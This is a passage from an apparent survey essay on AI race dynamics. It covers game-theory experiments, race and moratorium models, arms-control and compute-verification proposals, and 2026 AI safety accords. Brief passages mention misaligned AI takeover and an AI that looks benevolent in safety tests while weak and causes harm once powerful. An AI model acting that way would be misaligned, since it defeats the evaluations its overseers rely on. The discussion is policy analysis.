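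The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest is that the odds of a participant playing unsafe roughly doubled after a rival's unsafe move. Participants who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048, where *p* measures how easily chance could produce such a result), and it was not significant without first-round choices. When the participant's own last move had been unsafe, players in front were estimated to take slightly more risk. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations of position and previous moves found no significant effect of position. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that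 unsafe behaviour provokes more unsafe behaviour, but only weak evidence that falling behind does.

Like the base version of the 2019 model, the experiment leaves out shared danger. Participants who took risks could lose only their own points and never harmed anyone else. People might be more careful if a mistake would ruin everyone, or less careful if most of the harm fell on strangers.

### Language models in the same race

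Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models behaved within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

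Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies and compared the companies in front with those in last place. The table shows GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe moves, broken down by how its instructions described the company's executive.

| Executive's attitude to risk | In front | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
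| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% |

The first two rows fit the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking, and the last two contradict it. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because unsafe moves are faster, so the leaders in a reckless group are mostly the companies that were already taking the most risks. The same problem affects the human data, because nobody assigned positions at random. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference, and choices depended almost entirely on how the executive was described.

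It is also unclear whether the models tracked their positions in the race correctly. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so a model's response to being ahead or behind may partly reflect mistakes about the score.

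## Whether the winner of the race takes everything

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a company that finished half a step ahead took the whole prize. The early writers on AI races assumed something similar about real projects, but they ran together three separate claims:

- Only the first powerful AI matters, because nothing built later can change the outcome.
- Whoever owns that AI gets nearly all the benefit.
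- The owner's position lasts for good.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, humanity's survival could depend on how careful the first company to build an AI is, and that company could still share the benefits widely. A state could also take nearly everything for ten years and then lose its position.

### The first AI and later ones

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team builds an AI, and a single random draw then decides between success and disaster. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that only the winner's precautions count, because any team that built a disastrous AI earlier would itself have won. This reasoning covers disasters before the winner finishes, but a losing team could complete its own system a year later and cause a disaster.

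Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. The model counts only the leader's risk, so the chance of a disaster is 60 percent. If the second team also finishes its AI with the same precautions, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is only 8 percent (0.4 × 0.2), and the chance of at least one disaster is 92 percent. The second team might become more careful after losing, since it has less reason to hurry, or the winner might stop it. Counting only the leader's risk makes most sense if the winner can control what everyone else builds, which assumes that winning brings a lot of power.

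Shulman and Armstrong did not expect the first advanced systems to decide the whole outcome. They suggested that powers with a decisive advantage from early AI might use that advantage to enforce safety rules, and so "go slow" on the later steps of AI development.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that danger continues long after the first project succeeds. They list five catastrophic risks: takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions), misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI. Solving the technical problem of alignment removes only the first risk, which could return with a more powerful system. If they are right, a team that skimps on safety to win would gain less than the 2013 model assumes, because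 it could still lose everything later.

### A winner that rules for good

Shulman and Armstrong treat permanence as a separate worry. They give special attention to accidents, which could kill everyone and prevent future generations from existing. They add that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could also have permanent consequences, such as totalitarianism, if the state used it to secure its position.

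They cite *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, for this rather than arguing for it themselves. Caplan gives two main reasons why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Dictators die, and their successors often relax the system, as Soviet leaders did after Stalin and Chinese leaders did after Mao. Freer and richer countries also survive elsewhere, which weakens the rulers' faith in their own system. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and technology that prolonged a ruler's life would postpone succession. Caplan put the chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for another thousand at 5 percent, or 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one.

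Powerful AI could make such a government more stable, because a ruler would depend less on the loyalty of officials and soldiers. But the ruler would have to keep control of the AI, perhaps through many generations of more capable systems. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so there is little direct evidence about how long one could.

The winner's own government could also change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that superintelligence might make totalitarian rule last, but they point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. A democracy's victory is therefore less reassuring if such rule could become permanent.

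### Sharing the prize lowers enmity

The 2013 model has no separate variables for the winner's share of the benefits or for how long the winner keeps its position. Both affect enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's safe success is compared with a disaster.

Suppose two teams care only about their own gains, and the loser receives a share *S* of the prize. Winning is worth 1 − *S* and losing to a safe rival is worth *S*. Dividing both by 1 − *S*, so that winning is worth 1 as in the model, gives

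*e* = 1 − *S*/(1 − *S*) = (1 − 2*S*)/(1 − *S*)

The table shows the effect when the leader is 0.3 ahead, everyone knows it, and the teams reach the safest equilibrium.

| Loser's share | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Giving the loser a small share does little to reduce the risk. The first 20 percent reduces it by 10 percentage points, and the next 20 percent reduces it by another 50.

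How long the winner dominates has a similar effect. A government that plans 50 years ahead and values every year equally would, if a rival won, get nothing while the rival dominated and as much as a winner afterwards. Permanent domination gives an enmity of 1, but ten years of it gives only 0.2. With a publicly known lead of 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2 if domination were permanent, but would take full precautions if it lasted ten years. The leader's precautions therefore depend heavily on whether the loser can recover, even if the winner takes everything at first.

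### Teams that prefer a disaster to defeat

Such teams have an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Extending their model to an enmity of 2, with two teams and μ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, raising enmity above 1 makes no difference. The second team already takes no precautions at an enmity of 1, and the leader can still use its whole lead for safety. The formula Δ/*e* no longer applies above 1. When teams are ignorant, each keeps cutting its precautions as enmity rises. Above an enmity of 1.5, ignorance is more dangerous than public knowledge in this example, which reverses one of the paper's main results. At an enmity of 2, the ignorant teams' expected utility is 0, so the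 race is no better for them than certain disaster.

Real teams with such preferences could do worse than skip precautions. They might sabotage a rival's safety work, or deliberately release a dangerous system to stop the rival from succeeding.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that compares a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1. But the hypothetical officials later in the passage accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, which requires much less enmity. At any enmity above 0.2, a government would accept a 20 percent risk of disaster in order to win if the alternative were a rival's certain and safe victory. A government's willingness to take such a risk therefore does not show that it would prefer extinction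 to defeat.

### When companies would agree to share

Bova and colleagues spend much of their paper on whether companies would sign a windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of its profits. In their design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no company is bound to donate unless its rivals are too.

In the first case, companies sign an agreement to donate windfall profits before anyone knows who is ahead. If the winner gives away its whole windfall, winning and losing are worth the same, so nobody gains by cutting corners on safety. A company benefits from signing if it values the donated profits more than its expected result from an ordinary race. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, this means a company must value donated profits at least about 58 percent as much as profits it keeps. With five companies, the threshold falls to about 33 percent,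 because the ordinary race is more dangerous and each company is less likely to win it.

Companies that sign after learning each other's capabilities can give away less. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and donated profits are worth 60 percent as much as kept ones, pledging 53 percent of profits is enough for full precautions. That pledge also maximizes the leader's expected utility, raising it from 0.6 to about 0.79.

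These results are encouraging, but development costs nothing in the model. A real company would be reluctant to spend billions of dollars pursuing profits it had promised to give away, although the clause would apply only to extremely large profits and the company would keep ordinary ones.

Bova and colleagues also argue that the promise is credible because companies would rarely want to leave the clause after learning their positions. At that point a company still needs its rivals to be careful. But once it has won safely, it no longer needs their care, and keeping its promise only costs it money. If its victory is also permanent, nobody can make it pay. A promise to share therefore becomes less reliable as the victory becomes more complete, even though the race needs it more.

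States might find sharing the prize even harder. Bova and colleagues assume that it can be divided and exchanged like money, but a government may be racing mainly for military security, which it cannot give away as it could money.

### When a pause serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and makes its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, *W*, ranges from 0 to 1, and *C* can be any size. Another variable, σ, makes the result less predictable, so a lead or a cut in safety is less likely to decide the race.

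If the states are equally capable, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1

where *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. Each state does best by pausing even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1

The table applies these formulas.

| Winner's advantage *W* | σ | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing is always best if *C* is at least |
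|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, both states prefer a mutual pause but will race if they expect the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. In the first row, when a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a moratorium is possible only if each state believes the other will keep to it.

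Agreeing to pause is harder when one state is ahead. If the lead is 0.2, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* exceeds about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

Allowing a cost of catastrophe above 1 is mostly a change of units from the 2013 model, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0 however terrible it is, so a worse disaster appears in their model as lower enmity. In their terms, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), which is 0.2 if *W* is 1 and *C* is 4. A state that expects to lose the entire prize if a rival wins can therefore still have low enmity, provided it thinks extinction would be far worse.

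The model's assumptions favor a moratorium. In the model, somebody always builds superintelligence, even when both states pause, and a pause always makes the result perfectly safe. A real ban might last for decades without making anyone confident of success. The modeled race also ends when the first superintelligence is built, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own.

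They argue that the *perceived* harm of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows that concern about losing control has become respectable, but not that leaders would give up an advantage because of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the Trump administration had declared its aim of global AI dominance while showing little concern about alignment.

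### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. In Tan's model, a leader pays a cost *I* to deploy an AI worth *V*, which is safe with probability π. The follower receives a share *S* of the value, and a disaster costs each side *D*. Their expected payoffs are

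Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. With π at 0.8, *I* at 1 and nothing for the follower, leading is better whenever *V* is above 1.25, whatever *D* is. But if *D* is 10, the leader expects a profit only when *V* is above 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

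At a *V* of 2, the leader expects −1.4 and the follower −2. If *D* is 100 instead of 10, they expect −19.4 and −20. Leading is still better by 0.6, and the suicide region now extends to a *V* of 26.25. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the damage a war would do deters it from striking first.

The calculation is correct, but it only compares leading with following and leaves out the case where nobody deploys. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than −1.4, so neither would want to go first unless it expected the other to. Tan assumes each player would expect this, because the race is already under way and a rival's acceleration is the default. The suicide region is therefore better evidence that mutual suspicion is dangerous than that a race is unavoidable. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because their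 states can reduce the risk of catastrophe by pausing, whereas in Tan's basic model the risk is the same whoever deploys.

If a player believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the cost of disaster matters again, but now it gives the player a reason to hurry. If the player estimates its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, a disaster cost *D* of 10 adds 1 to the value of going first. Both players can believe that their own AI would be safer, though at most one can be right.

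Sharing the prize reduces the temptation to go first. In the example with *D* at 10, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value eliminates the suicide region. The necessary share rises to about 49 percent with *D* at 100, and approaches half as the disaster gets worse. Tan also considers making the leader deposit money that it would forfeit by deploying an uncertified system, but the full solution requires a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan concedes nobody could pay.

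### The case for racing and the replies to it

All these calculations take the value of winning as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the strongest case for racing, then also question whether the prize exists. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gains that advantage, and that a rival is racing or will race. If an authoritarian state won, it might abolish free elections and entrench its rule worldwide.

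Supporters can also grant that AI is dangerous. They argue that slowing down may achieve little, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. They add that delay would also postpone large benefits, such as cures for diseases. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This argument is serious because a leader with a large margin chooses more safety in the 2013 model, and a country that falls behind has no lead to use.

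Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a single step in capability may never be enough for domination. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leading state would also have to stop its rivals from stealing its models. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the most capable states. An intelligence explosion might create a larger gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading AI, in which case there would be no human winner.

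They illustrate the argument with payoffs for one of two similar states, in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

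Doubts about the prize are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Holding back is strictly better against a restrained rival only in the last row, which depends on cooperation bringing large benefits. Even there, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0.

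Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They say such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. In 2026, with Rendall, they wrote that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence, but warned that it might start if American leaders kept insisting that a race was under way.

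## Arms control for AI compared with arms control for nuclear weapons

If two states would both rather not race, but each expects the other to, they could try to make a verifiable agreement. Shulman considered this possibility in 2009. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe and broadly beneficial. Believers in an intelligence explosion replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how arms control for AI would differ from arms control for nuclear weapons.

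The nuclear record is better than that reply suggests. About nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others have the industry to build them but have not. But a treaty on AI might have to do better still. The world has survived several states having nuclear weapons, whereas a single secret AI project could lead to a worldwide accident or to one state's domination.

### Would a government hold back?

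Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence unless a "defeater" prevented it. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, in that people may not want to build such systems or governments may use laws, money or force to stop anyone from building them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he found it far from obvious that there would be any, or that active prevention could work indefinitely.

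Chalmers's one report of military opinion was discouraging. A West Point audience expected neither the armed forces nor the rest of the US government to hold back from developing AI. Chalmers added that an arms race might begin once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do. One audience's opinion is weak evidence about what a president would decide. The audience's reasoning also shows only that a state gains little by stopping alone. A state might still stop if it could see that its rivals had stopped too.

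In *Singularity Rising* (2012), James Miller imagined why a state might be unable to tell whether a rival was keeping an agreement on AI. In passages he posted beneath Tomasik's essay, rival nations understand that haste could destroy the world and desperately want an agreement, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. An American president considers letting the United States and China monitor each other's AI programmes, but rejects the idea because each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch and continue the real one in secret. Spies are unlikely to help, since the entire Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers. The president orders his own team to proceed quickly.

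Concern about AI safety does not necessarily make a government more peaceful. In Miller's scenario of a nuclear attack on China, the president's motive is caution. His team could activate an AI within a year, but without a rival it could spend a decade making the AI friendly.

Tomasik was more hopeful. He replied to readers that many real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, so a state that moves faster than agreed can expect a response, and that an international body could pay states to comply. One reader objected that surveillance would have to detect a project that might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. Another reported that Shulman's 2009 paper suggested lie detection and other advanced forms of transparency, but doubted that governments would tolerate them. Much of this pessimism depends on the assumption that a team of twenty could build the AI.

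### Stronger reasons for a treaty and greater obstacles

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control. The first two rows of the table are points in favour of a treaty on AI, and the others are points against one.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat from one more state that has it | Limited, because deterrence is stable and nuclear powers protect their allies | Possibly overwhelming, because that state might come to dominate the rest |
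| When the danger begins | Mainly when someone uses a weapon | During development, when an accident could harm everyone |
| Civilian cost of control | A state can give up bombs and keep its reactors | Limits could sacrifice large economic and medical benefits |
| Inputs | Rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment | Skilled researchers and computing hardware |
| Inspection | Can concentrate on those materials and sites | Must cover scientists and computers throughout each country |
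| Punishment | Possible after a violation | Perhaps impossible after a secret intelligence explosion |

Because AI has civilian benefits, Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks. They saw more promise in an agreement among states to develop AI slowly, with stricter precautions, and share the gains.

States have more reason to want a treaty on AI if the winner of the race could dominate the others, or if an accident could kill everyone. The prospect of domination also gives each state more reason to break the treaty, whereas the danger of an accident does not, because a state that cheated would be destroyed along with the rest. States that fear accidents more than they fear each other should therefore find an agreement easier to keep.

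Punishment is difficult because inspectors have to find a secret AI project before it finishes, whereas other states can impose sanctions on a nuclear violator even after it tests a bomb. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, and a state that finishes undetected wins a prize and escapes punishment. The last column shows the smallest penalty that would make cheating a loss on average.

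| Length of the secret project | Chance of finishing undetected | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 29% | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 0.002 |

If the prize is world domination, no penalty is likely to be 2.8 times as large as the prize. A treaty is much easier to enforce if cheating takes years, so a good treaty would both lengthen the time a violator needs and improve the inspectors' chances of catching one.

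### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Shulman and Armstrong also asked whether leaders had ever given up a military advantage because developing it might destroy the world. The closest case they discuss is from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air and kill everyone. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make others fuse in turn. Informal calculations at the time suggested that this was extremely improbable. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller confirmed the result in a formal report only in 1946, after the first tests.

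Shulman and Armstrong thought the episode offered relatively little evidence about how leaders would behave, because the physicists' answer was reassuring and nobody had to choose between building the bomb and protecting the planet. If the physicists had put the danger at 5 percent, the government's decision would be a useful precedent.

Calculation is also less likely to settle disagreements about the risk from AI. A rival's scientists could check whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because the physics of air is the same in every country. But Shulman and Armstrong warned that an AI might appear benevolent in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful. States could look at the same tests and still disagree about the risk, and those with the most optimistic estimates would be more likely to take the lead.

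The episode is perhaps a little more instructive than they allowed. It shows a wartime project relying on informal calculations for a question as important as extinction and leaving the formal report until afterwards, though it does not show how leaders weigh a known risk of extinction.

### What inspectors could look for today

Miller's twenty engineers would need a great deal of equipment to make much progress today. At the rate of computing assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations occupies about 12,700 specialised chips for three months. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other machinery, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the run needs about 19 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes. Shulman and Armstrong's phrase for nuclear weapons, "large specialized equipment", now describes frontier AI fairly well.

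The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has built a treaty proposal on this change. In 2010 its staff doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive global treaty. It now supports one because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the main rules:

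- States ban training runs above 10^24 operations.
- They approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and leave smaller ones alone.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- States ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

The limits are low. Training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum allowed. If an H100 does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the maximum and 400 years to do 10^26 operations. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule with unregistered chips, but could not secretly train a model on the scale of today's largest.

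Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If a country had 5 million chips and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 50,000 could do four training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. The owner would still have to gather and power them secretly, which is harder than hiding them in separate warehouses.

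New chips are easier to track because their supply chain is concentrated in a few places. In this way, they resemble bomb materials, which inspectors can track from a small number of plants.

Chips also resemble enrichment plants, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The same chips can run an existing model or train a new one, so inspectors need to know how their owner is using them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage.

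Shulman and Armstrong were too pessimistic about hardware. AI still needs only researchers and computers, as they claimed, but the computers used for frontier AI have become so numerous, expensive and distinctive that a treaty could be based on them.

### Better methods and the need to monitor people

Better methods could undo much of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24 after a little over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. By then, a model that takes 10^24 today would fall below the monitoring threshold. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to consider home computers as well.

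Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction in required compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty that controlled only chips could therefore fail with little warning.

The proposal therefore also bans some research, although Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. States would monitor these people through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, while narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. These controls are close to the "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists that Shulman and Armstrong predicted, so the growth of data centres has made only half of their verification problem easier.

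The other half is harder because AI can contribute to research. The proposal depends on states acting before AI can automate much of AI development. After that, Scher and colleagues say, a treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would need more invasive measures. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents can complete suggest that this point was much closer by late 2026 than when the proposal appeared a year earlier. Once AI reaches that point, a state could watch every known researcher and still miss work that agents were doing on ordinary, permitted chips.

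Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal has other drawbacks. Countries would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their powers to monitor computers and researchers, but Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

### Who would enforce an agreement?

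Shulman and Armstrong thought verification and enforcement might become manageable if powers with a decisive advantage from early AI enforced the safety rules. Chalmers similarly thought that if AIs of greater than human intelligence already existed, they might block another AI that badly wanted to create more powerful successors.

The suggestion offers no protection until somebody wins the first part of the race and enforcement begins. It may even encourage racing, since every state would rather be the enforcer than be subject to one. It also requires the winner to use its power for everyone's safety. A dominant enforcer would be at least close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, with all the risks of a bad singleton.

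AI could help inspectors without making anyone dominant, for instance by searching satellite images for undeclared data centres or comparing sales records with electricity use. But if one side built the inspection system, the other would have to worry that it overlooked its maker's violations. Each side would probably want its own, and people would still have to settle any disagreement between the two systems.

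The treaty proposal instead relies on a coalition, which Abecassis describes as a defensive military alliance and compares with alliances that former rivals formed against an urgent common threat. The United States and China would lead an executive council and draw in other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Broad membership matters because developers outside the agreement could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

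The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to states outside it. It would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's project. That might work against a small country. But if the violator were China or the United States, the others would have to attack a nuclear power or restart their own projects. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the violator can't get far ahead before anyone notices.

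The proposal makes this problem worse in one respect. It leaves existing chips in use under supervision so that people can keep today's AI services, which means a state that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues say decommissioning the chips and the factories could increase the time needed to a decade or more. They chose the more permissive version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

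Some writers doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. Separating them would reduce the economic cost of control but do less to prevent accidents, since a model trained for civilian customers could still be dangerous.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

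Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 fall far short of such a treaty. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

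1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The companies later agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

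The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments among its signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting their models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories commit in general terms to independent third-party evaluation, but developers promise to support evaluations of their own models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognise only the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French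 group CeSIA that the text is too weak.

Some of these measures could help a future treaty. Outside auditors would gain experience checking AI companies, and common tests would help governments agree on what counts as dangerous. But the accord's auditors report to the board of the company they audit, which gives a rival state no assurance. Neither text limits the size of training runs, requires anyone to register chips, lets one country inspect another or sets a penalty for breaking a promise. The US government did not sign the Paris Call, and no Chinese official or company signed either text.

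## The plan for a small team to build Friendly AI first

The Singularity Institute's alternative to a treaty was for a careful group to build a safe AI first. For years, the institute hoped to become that group or to assemble it.

### From nanotechnology to Friendly AI

The institute was founded with a different race in mind, between AI and nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that molecular nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, and that people needed to create an AI smarter than themselves before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005. The AI would start as a "seed", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. He did not yet worry much about its goals, because he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. According to MIRI's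 history, the founders set up the institute in 2000 to speed up progress towards such an AI.

Yudkowsky originally wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies to build an industry on top of it. He wrote that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and that a group working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms. After the institute's founding in July 2000, he added a note replacing this plan with one for a private research team, which would design the seed AI in three stages. His reason was that a better understanding of the problem might reduce the resources it needed. He kept the open-source plan as a fallback.

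By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It still wanted to finish first, but its rivals were now other AI projects, including any that believed, as Yudkowsky once had, that intelligence would bring good goals.

Building an AI remained a distant aim. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) listed theory, tools, and system design and implementation, but left most of the design and implementation to a second phase. According to notes from February 2011 published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference at Google to make contacts for a Friendly AI team "down the line".

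The first strategy in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, with researchers recruited from universities and from mathematics and programming competitions. The plan gave no schedule for building anything. The institute would invite four to eight more research associates if donations were steady, and hire two more full-time researchers if it received another $500,000. It also wanted lines of credit, because it kept running short of cash when it had to pay its staff.

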